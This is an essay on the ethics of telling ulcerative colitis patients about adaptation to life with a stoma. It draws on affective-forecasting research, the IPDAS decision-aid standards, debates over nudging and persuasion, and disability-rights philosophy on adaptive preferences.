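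Kahneman preferred experience utility because people sometimes choose badly. If we define a person's welfare as getting whatever they choose, no choice can be a mistake, even one they make in a temper and regret an hour later. A separate measure of how their life feels lets us check whether they chose well. Supporters of correction rely on such a check whenever they say a patient would be happier with the operation.

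Loewenstein and Ubel share Kahneman's doubts about choice, but they show that his alternative, measuring mood, has implications most people reject. People with paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people. If mood were all that mattered, a rise in paraplegia would hardly count as bad news, and a health service might stop spending money on preventing amputations. Yet people with these conditions often say they would make large sacrifices to recover what they lost. Loewenstein and Ubel think mood measures leave out things such as meaning and capabilities, which people care about even when they have little effect on happiness. A capability can matter to someone who never uses it. The colitis patient might want to be able to swim in the sea without planning for it, even if they only get to a beach every few years and losing that ability might never change the moods they report.

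Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness surveys and public policy* that people have preferences about things other than mental states. Someone who wants to keep their body intact doesn't get what they wanted by feeling fine after losing part of it. Adler therefore considers well-being surveys poor evidence of whether people's preferences are satisfied.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither the utility people experience nor the utility their choices reveal is an adequate measure of welfare alone, and that anyone judging welfare will have to combine the two in a way that suits the context. They were writing about public policy, where an official has to settle on some measure for everybody, whereas a colitis patient is deciding only their own case. One patient might reasonably care mostly about how the days will feel, and another more about what they can do.

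Swedloff (2014), writing in the *Temple Law Review*, asks scholars who use happiness research to argue for changes in the law to work out first how the happiness data relate to a fuller idea of well-being, and then whether a conflict between what people predict, experience and remember matters for their purpose. The designers of an aid face the same two tasks. They can tell patients that most people feel better than they expected to, which is a finding about feelings, but if they add that surgery is therefore the better choice, they are also deciding what a good life consists of.

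Some evidence suggests that colitis patients refuse surgery for reasons other than a gloomy forecast of life afterward. *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* starts from the observation that patients often refuse to have the colon removed, although data suggest it might improve their lives. Yet the surveyed patients who still had their colons valued life after the operation almost as highly as those who had had it. The survey didn't establish why any particular patient had refused, but as a group these patients were not undervaluing the result. They may have feared the operation itself, hoped for a better drug, or minded losing an organ. Information about adaptation would not address the first two reasons and might do little about the third.

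### Choosing for a later self

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a harder problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. As Mathony and Messerli summarize it in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, an experience is transformative if a person has never had it before and it changes their core preferences, such as becoming a parent for the first time. Paul argues that deciding about such an experience is especially difficult because people can't simulate it in their minds.

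A permanent stoma would be new to the colitis patient, but it is less certain whether it would change their core preferences. Some people may have different priorities after the operation, and others may have the same ones. If the patient's core preferences would change, the patient can't tell how good the new life would be by imagining it. Even a perfect description of that life would leave open whether to judge it by what they care about now or what they will care about later.

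People can have good evidence about something without being able to imagine it. Someone who has never broken a leg has excellent reasons to avoid it, learned from other people, and reports from people with stomas could inform patients in the same way. These reports can make up fairly well for a patient's lack of experience, but they help less with the change in preferences, because the people giving them may be judging their lives by values that the patient doesn't yet have.

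Mathony and Messerli offered a different reply, based on 84 studies of affective forecasting. They sorted the studies into those about transformative experiences and those about other experiences, then calculated each group's average forecasting error using Hedges's g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The average was 0.705 for transformative experiences and 0.696 for the rest. In both groups people overpredicted the effect on their happiness, and the difference between the groups was well within the margin of 0.24 that the researchers treated as negligible. They concluded that people predict both kinds of experience about equally badly, so the errors don't arise because an experience is transformative.

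They offer two explanations. The same biases may be at work in both cases, and past experience may not help much if people remember it inaccurately. In either case, the colitis patient, who has been on failing drugs before, may feel sure about what another year of them would be like and could be wrong. An aid that questioned only patients' forecasts about the unfamiliar option, the stoma, could miss errors in their forecasts about the drugs.

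A defender of Paul can reject the test's assumption that errors in predicted happiness show how well people can imagine an experience. The colitis patient might correctly predict a happiness score of seven out of ten after surgery and still have no idea what daily life would be like. The test also does not address which preferences should count.

If people's contentment after a change were enough to show that the change was good for them, anything that taught them to be satisfied with less would count as good. This is a problem for judging a treatment by the patient's later values, although that approach has some appeal because the patient may live with those values for fifty years. Philosophers discuss the problem as one of adaptive preferences, and disability-rights critics object to how readily others apply the term to disabled people. Adapting by learning new skills raises no such worry,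 but *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* suggests that denying one's condition, losing sight of what full health is like or lowering one's expectations may be less desirable. A single rating of life with a stoma would not distinguish between these kinds of adaptation.

Judging only by present values also has a drawback, because it lets a frightened 28-year-old decide for their 45-year-old self, who may share none of those fears and would have to live with the result.

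Later values can't settle the choice alone, because they depend on what the patient chooses. If the patient has surgery, they will probably have come to terms with the stoma by 35. If they spend those seven years on drugs instead, they may have come to terms with hospital appointments and planning journeys around toilets. Colitis patients who had never had surgery also rated their own health highly, so people can evidently be content on that path too. If the patient would later approve of whichever decision they made, knowing this doesn't help them choose. They still have to decide which of the two people to become, and it is hard to see why a surgeon or a software company should make that choice for them.

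### What the standards for decision aids require

An aid can give patients plenty of information and still leave the weighing to them. The main rules for doing this come from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), whose central ideal is balance. An international collaboration of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers maintains the standards.

Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles for the collaboration and found that only 12 defined "balance". They combined those definitions to define balance as the complete and unbiased presentation of the options, in content and format, in a way that lets people process the information without bias. "Complete" means covering every relevant option, along with its risks, benefits, uncertainties, procedures and consequences.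 "Unbiased" means giving positive and negative information equal weight and passing no value judgement on it. Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, added that the presentation should not favour one option over another.

That addition still allows information that makes one option look better, as accurate death rates often do. If most people with stomas live well, saying so is no more biased than giving the death rate for elective surgery, as long as the aid gives the same kind of information about the drugs.

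*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current standards. It was published in June 2026 after two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries. The standards contain seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten "essential" criteria for reducing biased decisions, and 54 "enhancing" criteria that are desirable but optional. A change needed the support of 66% of voters in each of four groups: patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers, according to the policy brief *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025).

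One of the seven qualifying criteria deals with life after treatment. The aid must either ask patients which good and bad features of the options matter most to them, or describe what it is like to experience the physical, psychological and social consequences. A colitis aid could therefore meet this criterion by asking "How important is it to you to avoid a stoma?" without describing life with one. A patient who pictures that life wrongly would answer "extremely", and the aid would then treat a mistaken forecast as a personal value. Leaving the weighing to patients only makes sense if they know what they are weighing, so an aid for this decision should both describe the consequences and ask patients what matters to them.

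Balance is one of the essential criteria, and Stacey and colleagues describe it as neutral, unbiased, non-directive and complete. But the update moved another criterion, describing the uncertainty around probabilities, from essential to enhancing. An aid could therefore say that most people adjust to a stoma, without indicating how much outcomes vary, and still satisfy the uncertainty rules. A new criterion, that developers report the source of personalised evidence such as a model's estimate of one patient's risk, is also only enhancing, although patients have an obvious interest in where a prediction about their own future well-being came from.

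It is also hard to tell whether an aid is balanced. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that had checked this with at least ten people, all by asking users. The share of users who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%, and was higher where the aid set the options side by side. Users' answers show whether an aid seems fair, but users may not notice what it leaves out. Official appraisals may be too easy to pass. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* examined 51 aids and found that 96% showed good and bad features in a balanced way, but few reported whether the patients involved in developing them had lived with the condition.

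### Whether silence is neutral

The law on consent sets a minimum for what patients must be told. In *Providing Information About Options*, a background chapter for the IPDAS standards, Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2012) explain that in most jurisdictions health professionals must make sure patients understand their condition, the recommended procedure, its possible benefits and harms, and the alternatives. They observe that what patients want to know, such as how far they will be able to manage alone after treatment, often differs from what professionals think important. The researchers want decision aids to answer such questions as well.

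Doctors in the United Kingdom have to disclose material risks. Under the Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. If the colitis patient tells the surgeon that the bag is their only objection, a risk of leaks or skin damage would easily count as material. Evidence that people tend to cope better than they expected is harder to fit under this test because it isn't a risk. A surgeon who left it out might meet the legal minimum and still leave the patient badly informed. The duty also falls on clinicians, so it offers little protection to a patient who asks a chatbot at home.

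Suppose an aid gives the death rates, the complications and instructions for changing a bag, but leaves out how people find life with a stoma. Abhyankar and colleagues warn that people tend to ignore missing information and may overvalue or undervalue a treatment as a result. The omission therefore pushes fearful and hopeful patients in different directions. It doesn't leave them with a balanced picture, though the designers might think it neutral because it keeps their own opinions out of the decision.

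An aid that tells patients about adaptation isn't necessarily neutral. Abhyankar and colleagues concede that developers have to frame information somehow and that every framing can influence people. They also report a dispute about whether an aid may deliberately counter a bias patients already have. Even a developer who wants to stay neutral has to decide what counts as the full evidence on adaptation.

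An aid for patients considering a colostomy would have to include the trade-off results. Patients told only that people with colostomies are nearly as happy as everyone else might conclude that a colostomy hardly matters, but the typical patient in Loewenstein and Ubel's project would have given up a year and a half out of ten to be rid of one. If the aid reported only that result, readers might conclude that life with a colostomy is miserable, which is also wrong. The aid could show both findings together, note that researchers disagree about how to reconcile them, and ask the patient which matters more to them.

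## When information about adaptation becomes steering

Some ethicists would let a decision aid favour one option for certain decisions. They reason that if every way of presenting a treatment influences patients, the aid's designer may as well influence them for the better. Others think an aid starts steering patients well before it favours an option. For the colitis patient, the dispute is about how to word a few sentences on life with a stoma.

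### Decisions where an aid might take sides

In *Decision Aids*, Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013) argued that developers should not always aim for balance, and called their arguments controversial but justified. One of them, Robert Volk, was later the lead author of the 2026 IPDAS standards, which treat balance as essential. The paper describes three decisions in which an aid might nudge, and Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice* describes them in more detail.

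Some men with early-stage prostate cancer can reasonably choose active surveillance, which means regular monitoring instead of immediate surgery or radiation. Many doctors don't mention it or don't discuss it in depth. A decision aid that gave surveillance extra prominence would make up for this, but such emphasis is corrective only if ordinary practice already tilts the choice against a reasonable option.

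Screening for bowel cancer meets a different condition, because it has little risk and a large benefit. Guidelines recommended that people aged 50 to 75 have one of four tests. The aid would compare the four evenly and leave out the option of no test. But leaving it out may achieve little. *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, a trial of two such aids, found that discussing "no screening" had little effect on people's interest in screening, though it made the aid seem more balanced and less clear.

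After a blood clot in a deep vein, most patients do equally well on warfarin tablets or heparin injections. Warfarin requires frequent blood tests and giving up alcohol and some foods, while heparin requires an injection once or twice a day. The aid would ask patients which of these burdens matter most to them, then nudge them toward the treatment that fits their answers.

The colitis patient's choice doesn't fit any of these conditions neatly. The surgeon has already offered the operation, so nobody is neglecting it. The evidence that planned surgery leads to better outcomes is weak, so the reasoning about screening doesn't apply. The blood-clot case comes closest, because the patient could tell the aid that sleep and travel matter most, and the aid could point out that surgery might help with both. But most people know what an injection is like, whereas this patient's answers about a stoma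 depend on the forecast that may be wrong.

Supporters of nudging could reply that the patient's own expectations are already biased. Abhyankar and colleagues describe the argument that an unbalanced aid can offset this bias and leave patients with a balanced view overall. It might put a neglected option first or report what similar patients chose. But the designer would have to know how large the error in patients' forecasts is, and survey results differ. Boyd's colostomy ratings suggest a sizeable error, while the survey of colitis patients found almost none. An aid that corrected colitis patients for the larger error would introduce a bias of its own.

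### Affective paternalism

A later proposal starts from patients' emotions. In *Medical Homo Ignorans, Shared Decision Making, and Affective Paternalism*, a 2024 commentary in *Medical Decision Making*, Tinghög, Persson and Västfjäll argue that clinicians too often hand over facts and leave patients to make sense of them. Some patients avoid frightening information altogether. Others weigh the options sensibly while comparing them, but then choose by whichever feature arouses the strongest feeling. For the colitis patient, that feature would probably be the bag.

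Feelings also affect what people believe about risk. People who dislike a treatment tend to judge it more dangerous and less useful. A patient who finds stomas disgusting might therefore overestimate the danger of the operation and underestimate the relief it would bring, and telling them the correct death rate would not lessen their disgust.

Tinghög and his co-authors call their remedy "affective paternalism". The clinician acknowledges the patient's fears and hopes, helps them face unpleasant information, and presents probabilities vividly so that they feel the difference between them. The clinician may also encourage reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently to change how it feels. The aim is for patients to weigh facts and feelings together, and the commentary contrasts this with nudges, which steer behaviour.

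It is hard to tell when a feeling has too much weight. Disgust at the bag might be a passing reaction that keeps the patient from considering anything else, or it might express how much the patient cares about keeping their body intact. Reappraisal could help with a passing reaction, but using it on a settled value would mean talking the patient out of that value. The commentary doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. It also advises physicians to promote active care more to patients who generally prefer less treatment, which goes beyond helping them think.

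The ethicist Jennifer Zamzow defended a narrower duty in a conference talk, summarised in *#BELHP2014 Panel 5, Behavioral Economics and the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Fernandez Lynch, 2014). Her example was a recently paralysed man who asks doctors to end life-sustaining treatment because his injury feels worse than death. She argued that clinicians owe such patients help with their forecasts, because clinicians know how other people's reactions to similar injuries changed over time. The duty applies when the stakes are high and a patient is especially likely to forecast badly, and it doesn't extend to pushing a particular choice.

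### Objections to steering

Clinicians and patients may disagree about what is good for the patient. In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, 89 junior doctors and 336 laypeople judged imaginary conversations with a patient who had advanced cancer and was choosing between chemotherapy and hospice care. Both groups viewed the conversations more favourably when they included a nudge, but the doctors preferred a nudge towards hospice and the laypeople preferred one towards chemotherapy. A designer can therefore infer little about which way to nudge from the public's general approval of nudging.

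Even some advocates of persuasion would hold back here. In *Beneficent Persuasion*, Swindell, McGuire and Halpern (2010; Scott Halpern, not Jodi Halpern, who wrote about forecasting) argue that physicians should use the psychology of decisions to persuade patients when one option clearly serves the patient's long-term goals. When the best option is uncertain or depends on balancing different values, they think the clinician should only point out biases that may be affecting the patient's decision. In their example, a dialysis patient who has lost a leg and a partner wants to stop treatment. They think the doctor should tell the patient about impact bias but not argue for either choice.

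The same paper shows how easily a persuader can get the facts wrong. Its example of impact bias is a patient who delays a colostomy for fear of being unhappy, although people who have had the operation supposedly rate their quality of life as unchanged and wish they had had it sooner. The paper cites the survey by Smith and colleagues, but former patients in that survey gave lower ratings, which a doctor who relied on the example would leave out.

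Influence can also be hard to notice when every sentence is true. Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan (2014), in *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation*, describe two imaginary women with breast cancer. Eve needs chemotherapy but doesn't want it, so her doctor tells her she has an 85% chance of avoiding a serious infection. Jennifer wants chemotherapy but would gain almost nothing from it, so her doctor tells her that 15% of patients go into hospital with an infection. Both statements describe the same risk, worded to reassure Eve and alarm Jennifer. Neither woman would know that her doctor had chosen the wording to influence her decision.

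Readers could stop trusting an aid that conceals information in this way. If the colitis patient found out that the designers had left out unhappy patients, they would have good reason to doubt the death rates too. How people react to persuasion depends partly on the method. Schoenborn, Hannum and colleagues (2024), in *Older women's perspectives on the ethics of persuasion in doctor-patient communication*, interviewed 20 older women in the Baltimore area and found mixed views on whether doctors should persuade at all. The women reacted worst to emotional appeals and were more positive about facts and patient stories. They were also more accepting of persuasion when the harm was severe and certain, but life with a stoma doesn't fit that description.

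Defenders of nudges often say that anyone with a firm preference can resist them. Evidence from advance directives, the forms on which seriously ill people record the care they want, seems to support this. Scott Halpern's team found that patients chose comfort-oriented care more often when the form made it the default, and the same was true of life-extending care. When the researchers explained what they had done, no patient changed their answer. Some ethicists concluded that the patients endorsed their choices and had no strong preference that the default could have overridden.

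Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, thinks this conclusion is backwards. She calls a choice hard when a person prefers each option in some respects and has not settled how to trade those respects against each other. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent. Suppose the colitis patient is torn between undisturbed nights and an intact body, and a slightly lower death rate wouldn't decide the matter. They still have to work out what matters more to them, and a nudge could settle the choice before they do. Raskoff argues that this infringes their autonomy even if they later feel content. In her view, such patients are easy to nudge because they lack a firm preference, and it is important not to nudge them for the same reason.

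### If no presentation is neutral

Advocates of nudging reply that influence is unavoidable. A surgeon describing two operations has to mention one first. A post on a BMJ blog argues that every choice already has some arrangement, so the alternative to a deliberate arrangement is an arbitrary one. The publisher's summary of Blumenthal-Barby's later book, *Good Ethics and Bad Choices*, goes further and suggests that purely rational persuasion may be a fiction.

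This is a good answer to anyone who demands an aid with no influence at all, but it doesn't show that a designer may pick the arrangement that produces the most operations. Raskoff points out that people can design an unavoidable arrangement well, for example by encouraging patients to stop and reflect, or badly. An aid that has to put one option first can alternate the order between patients.

Some influences also shrink when the information is complete. In *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, Inarimori and Maeda (2026) asked people in Japan to imagine discussing with a doctor whether to attempt resuscitation if their comatose mother's heart stopped. When the doctor mentioned only that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, about 53% agreed to forgo it. When the doctor mentioned only that it might make her suffer more, 79% did. In a second experiment, everyone read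 both sentences, and the order made no significant difference: 73% agreed when the benefit came last and 76% when the harm did. The participants were online volunteers considering a hypothetical case, but leaving a sentence out had far more effect than moving one, and designers have full control over what they leave out.

Openness might answer the objection about hidden influence, but it may not make a nudge easier to resist. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that doctors say outright that they are presenting information in a certain way to explain their recommendation. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they consented to being nudged, and then made a charitable donation the default for all of them. The default worked equally well on those who had refused. Donating to charity is very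 different from deciding about surgery, but the result suggests that a warning alone may not protect patients who don't want to be influenced.

Before offering help beyond information, a clinician could ask whether the patient wants it and respect the answer. *Choosing how to decide* (Abernethy, 2026) proposes this for decisions at the end of life. The clinician first gives the basic medical facts. If the patient wants more help, the clinician asks whether they would welcome a recommendation, or challenges to their views and values. The patient can change these answers at any time. A colitis aid could likewise ask whether the patient would like to examine their expectations of life with a stoma. That would reach patients who would never think to raise the subject. But Abernethy assumes a skilled clinician with enough time and a trusting relationship with the patient, and a patient alone with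 a chatbot has none of these.

### Tests for a message

Philosophers writing about nudges have tended to ask whether the influence is transparent, whether it respects the person's rationality, and whether the person can easily resist it. In *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, Kiener (2021) tests these conditions with two unusual cases.

Betty has early cervical cancer but doesn't believe it, partly because racial prejudice makes her distrust her black doctor. She does trust white men from her own religious community, so the doctor asks a white male nurse from that community to tell her only that she should take the evidence seriously. She then looks at the evidence properly and agrees to surgery because of what it shows. The influence was hidden, hard to resist and dependent on a prejudice, yet her consent seems valid.

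Alan publicly urges people to volunteer for medical research but never does so himself. A researcher ambushes him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what is happening and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. The influence meets all three conditions, but Kiener still thinks the consent is invalid because the researcher set a trap that made Alan's decision worse.

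Kiener concludes that what matters is whether the clinician could justify the influence to the patient, given what clinicians owe patients. Clinicians should honour patients' trust, let them pursue their own idea of a good life, and assist their decision without controlling it. The familiar conditions still help show whether such a justification exists. They also suggest five practical tests for an aid that presents evidence about adaptation.

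Whether information steers a patient depends partly on whether it is true and complete. Kiener imagines a doctor who persuades a patient who believes vaccine conspiracy theories to accept a vaccine by reinforcing a different conspiracy theory. The vaccine may benefit her, but the doctor has undermined her decision by giving her a false reason. Leaving out information can undermine a decision in a similar way, as the resuscitation experiment suggests.

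Designers should also ask whether a patient who learned the purpose of the wording would have good reason to feel tricked. Checking that the message still works after disclosure isn't enough, because people may follow a nudge even after someone has explained it.

The message should influence patients through their own reasons. *Paternalistic persuasion*, a paper on doctors' influence, distinguishes convincing patients from persuading them. Patients who are convinced find that their preferences change or become clearer, while those who are persuaded consent but still prefer something else. A colitis patient who was convinced might explain the decision by saying "I thought I would have to give up travelling, and I don't", whereas one who was persuaded might say "the program kept bringing it up".

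Patients should be able to ignore information about adaptation easily. Kiener distinguishes influences that take unusual willpower to resist from those that take special knowledge, such as knowing how a framing effect works. A button for skipping a page reduces the willpower needed, but it doesn't help a patient who hasn't noticed the framing.

Finally, designers can ask whether the aid would present equally strong evidence against the option it favours. If research had found that people with stomas are less happy than patients expect, would the aid report that just as prominently?

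### Five messages about a stoma

Suppose researchers had followed 100 people with colitis like this patient's, and a year after surgery 80 rated their lives at 8 out of 10 and 20 rated them at 3. An aid with these figures could still approach the patient in quite different ways.

| Message | True and complete? | Survives disclosure? | Works through reasons? | Easy to ignore? | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
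| Bare average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If drugs get the same |
| Average with its spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If drugs get the same |
| One cheerful testimonial | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Recalling past recoveries | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it covers both options |
| "Your fear is a known bias" | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose the aid gives only the average, telling the patient that people rate life after surgery at 7 out of 10. This is true, but nobody in the study gave that rating: 80 people answered 8 and 20 answered 3. The average would be the same if all 100 had answered 7, so a patient worried about ending up miserable can't tell from it whether anyone gave a low rating. The message therefore fails on completeness, but it is otherwise harmless, and adding a sentence would fix it.

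The aid now gives the spread as well as the average: 80 people in 100 rated their lives at 8, and 20 rated them at 3. Giving both numbers avoids choosing between the reassuring wording that Eve heard and the alarming wording that Jennifer heard. To be complete, the aid should also mention that these people had chosen surgery, and that feeling well is not the same as being glad to have a stoma.

This message passes every test if the aid gives matching figures for people who started a third drug. That is currently hard to do because so few studies compare surgery with a third drug. If there are no such figures, the aid should include a note saying so next to the surgical results. Otherwise, patients may assume that surgery is better because it is better documented.

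A decision aid might include a film of a woman with a stoma who climbs out of a swimming pool and says she wishes she had had the operation years ago. Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher recommend hearing from patients who have "been there" as one way to correct mistaken forecasts, and one swimmer is enough to correct a patient's belief that nobody can swim with a stoma. But the film also suggests that most people end up like her, which one case can't show. A patient who learned that the designers had picked the woman for her cheerfulness would rightly feel misled. The image may also stay with patients after they have decided to disregard it.

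Trials can test whether testimonials change forecasts or choices. To make the selection fair, the designers could choose several speakers by a published rule, include someone who regrets the operation, and also film people who stayed on medication.

**Recalling past recoveries.** The aid prompts patients to recall something about their illness that they once dreaded and later managed, and to write down what helped. Swindell and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for people who have recently become disabled. The aid can state its purpose openly, and patients supply all the evidence themselves and can skip the exercise. But the exercise covers only successes, and people remember past feelings poorly, so their answers may describe the events as better than they were.

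The exercise also supports surgery less than it first appears to. A patient who has coped with three years of flares has shown they can adapt, which could be a reason for confidence about another year on drugs. The exercise would be fair enough to pass if it included questions about how they might cope with each option and whether there is anything about their illness they never got used to.

**"Your fear is a known bias."** The aid tells the patient that their dread of a stoma is an example of impact bias. It does so openly, so the message passes the test of disclosure, but it fails the other four. Research on groups can't establish that this patient is mistaken, and colitis patients as a group may hardly make the error. The message also doesn't address the patient's reasons. A patient who is afraid of leaks at work needs to know how often leaks happen and what people do about them. The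 message is hard to reject, because any objection can look like more of the same bias. Finally, few designers would tell a patient who is hopeful about the third drug that their hope is a known bias.

A milder version could be acceptable. The aid might explain that people often overestimate how long they will be unhappy after a setback, that they can overestimate how much a new treatment will improve their lives for the same reason, and that this patient may not make either mistake. Abernethy adds that clinicians who point out a possible bias should admit that they have biases too, and that they can question a patient's reasoning without naming a bias. The aid could ask what the patient thinks would be hardest about a stoma, then give the evidence on that.

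## What disability-rights critics say

A decision aid that describes life with a stoma also conveys a view of how disability affects a life. Disability-rights thinkers have challenged such views for decades, and their arguments offer reasons both to correct patients' forecasts and to be wary of doing so. They want patients to hear how disabled people rate their own lives, because they think ignorance and prejudice lead people to refuse treatments that would leave them disabled. But they also distrust the professionals who would provide this information. A hospital might quote only cheerful disabled people, or treat their cheerfulness as a psychological illusion. It might even use the same evidence to justify cutting a stoma nurse's hours.

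### What doctors assume

Lisa Iezzoni, a health policy researcher in Boston who has multiple sclerosis, led a survey of 714 practising American physicians. In the survey, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life (Holland Bloorview, *Most doctors hold distorted view disabled life, American survey finds*). Only 40.7% felt very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as others (Harvard Gazette, *Survey finds doctors have negative perception of patients with disability*, 2021).

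Disabled people's own ratings of their quality of life are somewhat lower on average, so "worse" is not in itself a mistaken answer. Doctors' mistake is to overestimate the difference, which older research measures more directly. Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, cite a review of over a dozen studies in which health professionals significantly underestimated disabled people's quality of life. Even directors of muscular dystrophy clinics underestimated how satisfied ventilator users were. The specialists in Boyd's colostomy study, however, rated life with a colostomy fairly highly, so the error may vary with the condition. A colitis patient can't know whether their doctor makes this error, which is one reason to put the evidence in an aid that doesn't depend on the surgeon's attitude.

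Congress accepted a similar argument about prenatal testing in 2008. Disability advocates had long complained that parents who learned that a fetus had Down syndrome heard a list of medical problems but little about how people with the condition live. The Prenatally and Postnatally Diagnosed Conditions Awareness Act called for current, evidence-based information on the range of outcomes, including educational and psychosocial ones. It also supported telephone hotlines and contact with other families. Its sponsors were Sam Brownback, who opposed abortion, and Edward Kennedy, who supported abortion rights. The Act authorised grants but did not require every doctor to provide this information, and Congress passed it without funding it.

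Unlike the colitis patient, prospective parents are forecasting someone else's life. The law is still a useful precedent because it called for information on a range of outcomes and didn't favour either decision.

### Harm, difference and variation

Philosophers disagree about whether disability makes people worse off at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's February 2026 entry sets out the main positions and suggests that they are closer than they look.

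On the harm view, a disability typically lowers a person's well-being. Few philosophers now take this to mean that disabled lives are tragic. According to Thomas Crawley, the most plausible version claims only that, prejudice aside, a disability is more likely than not to leave someone at least somewhat worse off. Defenders of the harm view often argue that disabilities close off options. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman reply that the good things in life come in many forms, and that most people have more ways of reaching them than they need. A patient who gives up rugby after surgery, for example, can find friendship and physical challenge elsewhere. But the patient has fewer alternatives if something else goes wrong, and some defenders of a modest harm view base their case on that loss of security.

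The best-known alternative is the mere-difference view, which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* and later work. She distinguishes quality of life in one area from quality of life overall. Being gay can make life harder in particular ways, but few people would conclude that gay people have worse lives overall. Barnes argues that the particular difficulties of disability don't justify that conclusion about disabled people either. She quotes Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was gradually losing her sight and was inclined to turn down a cure. Atkinson described blindness as a loss in one area of life that came with a gain in another.

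Barnes accepts that disability can be bad for some people. In an interview published by Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer as *New Podcast Release*, she compares it to having children, which can be one of the most rewarding things in a person's life or can ruin it, depending on circumstances. Her view mainly concerns physical disabilities, and it covers the effects of disability itself, not those of prejudice. A patient choosing an operation also has to live with inadequate toilets and squeamish colleagues, so an aid can't simply tell them that a stoma is a mere difference.

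Pain is an obvious difficulty for the view. *Well-Being, Pain and the Mere-Difference View of Disability* explains that Barnes treats pain as a local harm, comparable to the painful parts of being female. That reply works better for occasional pain than for pain that dominates every day. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also object that if disability were neutral, causing it would not be wrong. Barnes answers that causing it without consent would be an unjustified interference, and that becoming disabled involves a difficult transition even if being disabled is neutral. The colitis patient would consent to the operation, but would still have to get through the transition.

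The Encyclopedia describes "complex variation views", on which the effects of disability differ so much between people and settings that no strong generalisation holds. Suppose a disability made life worse for 40% of people, better for 40%, and neither for 20%. Calling that disability probably harmful or probably neutral would be wrong, whatever its average effect. The Encyclopedia says that Barnes seems to hold such a view, as do several philosophers usually placed on the other side of the debate.

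The entry uses two life-saving procedures to illustrate why variation matters. One always moderately restricts how far a limb can move. The other has no effect or a slightly good one in 98% of cases, but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in 2%. Their average harm might be about the same, yet a cautious patient and a bold one could sensibly choose differently. An aid that accounts for variation would also report which circumstances seem to affect the outcome.

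Some disabilities may be bad for nearly everyone who has them. In *Disabilities and wellbeing*, Shepherd (2018) agrees with Barnes about deafness, blindness and some mobility impairments, but argues that conditions which take away most of a person's control over their situation tend to be harmful in themselves. By that test a stoma should count as a milder disability, because people with one can still direct their own lives, though leaks may disrupt their plans.

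All these views compare life with a disability to life without one. But severe colitis is disabling too, so even a firm believer in the harm view could favour the stoma.

### Sour grapes

Much of the evidence an aid would offer comes from reports by people with disabilities, and some philosophers doubt how much those reports can show. Jon Elster illustrated the problem with Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they must be sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is questionable because it was formed in response to limited options. Sceptics suspect that disabled people who call their lives good have adapted in the same way. On this account, a person with a stoma who says they no longer miss swimming has lowered their standards to fit what they can still do.

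Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the fox's preference. Elster objects that the fox formed it without reflection, because the grapes seemed out of reach. Martha Nussbaum objects that going without grapes is worse for the fox. Barnes replies to Nussbaum's version. To classify contentment with a disability as an adaptive preference in this sense, sceptics must already know that the disability makes life worse. That is the point in dispute, and disabled people's reports are evidence about it. Unless sceptics have an independent reason to think these people are badly off, they are using their own view of disability to dismiss the evidence against it.

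This reply rules out dismissing a report merely because it is surprising. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, likewise faults outsiders' intuition that certain conditions must be horrible. A sceptic can still look for independent evidence, such as severe pain, or months of life that the same people say they would trade for a cure. The reply also doesn't address Elster's version, which depends on how someone came to a preference.

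Barnes also argues that the sceptic's method proves too much, because one could use it to explain away gay people's contentment with being gay, or women's with being women. Bagenstos and Schlanger add that people without disabilities have adapted to their circumstances too. A healthy 28-year-old who can't imagine being happy without running has preferences shaped by being able to run. The Encyclopedia concludes from the debate that people should apply any test for adaptive preferences to disability exactly as they would to emigrating, marrying or having a child.

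Even so, some favourable reports deserve more weight than others. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. A woman who says that she values her life as a deaf person is an authority on that, and Marsh thinks it is unjust not to believe her. If she says that deafness hasn't made her worse off, she is comparing her life with one she may never have led. If she says that deaf people in general are no worse off, she needs evidence about many other people.

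People with stomas can make some of these comparisons from experience. Someone who had severe colitis for five years and has had a stoma for ten has lived with both, although they may remember the colitis poorly. But they can't know how they would have done on a drug they never took, which is the option our patient is comparing with surgery.

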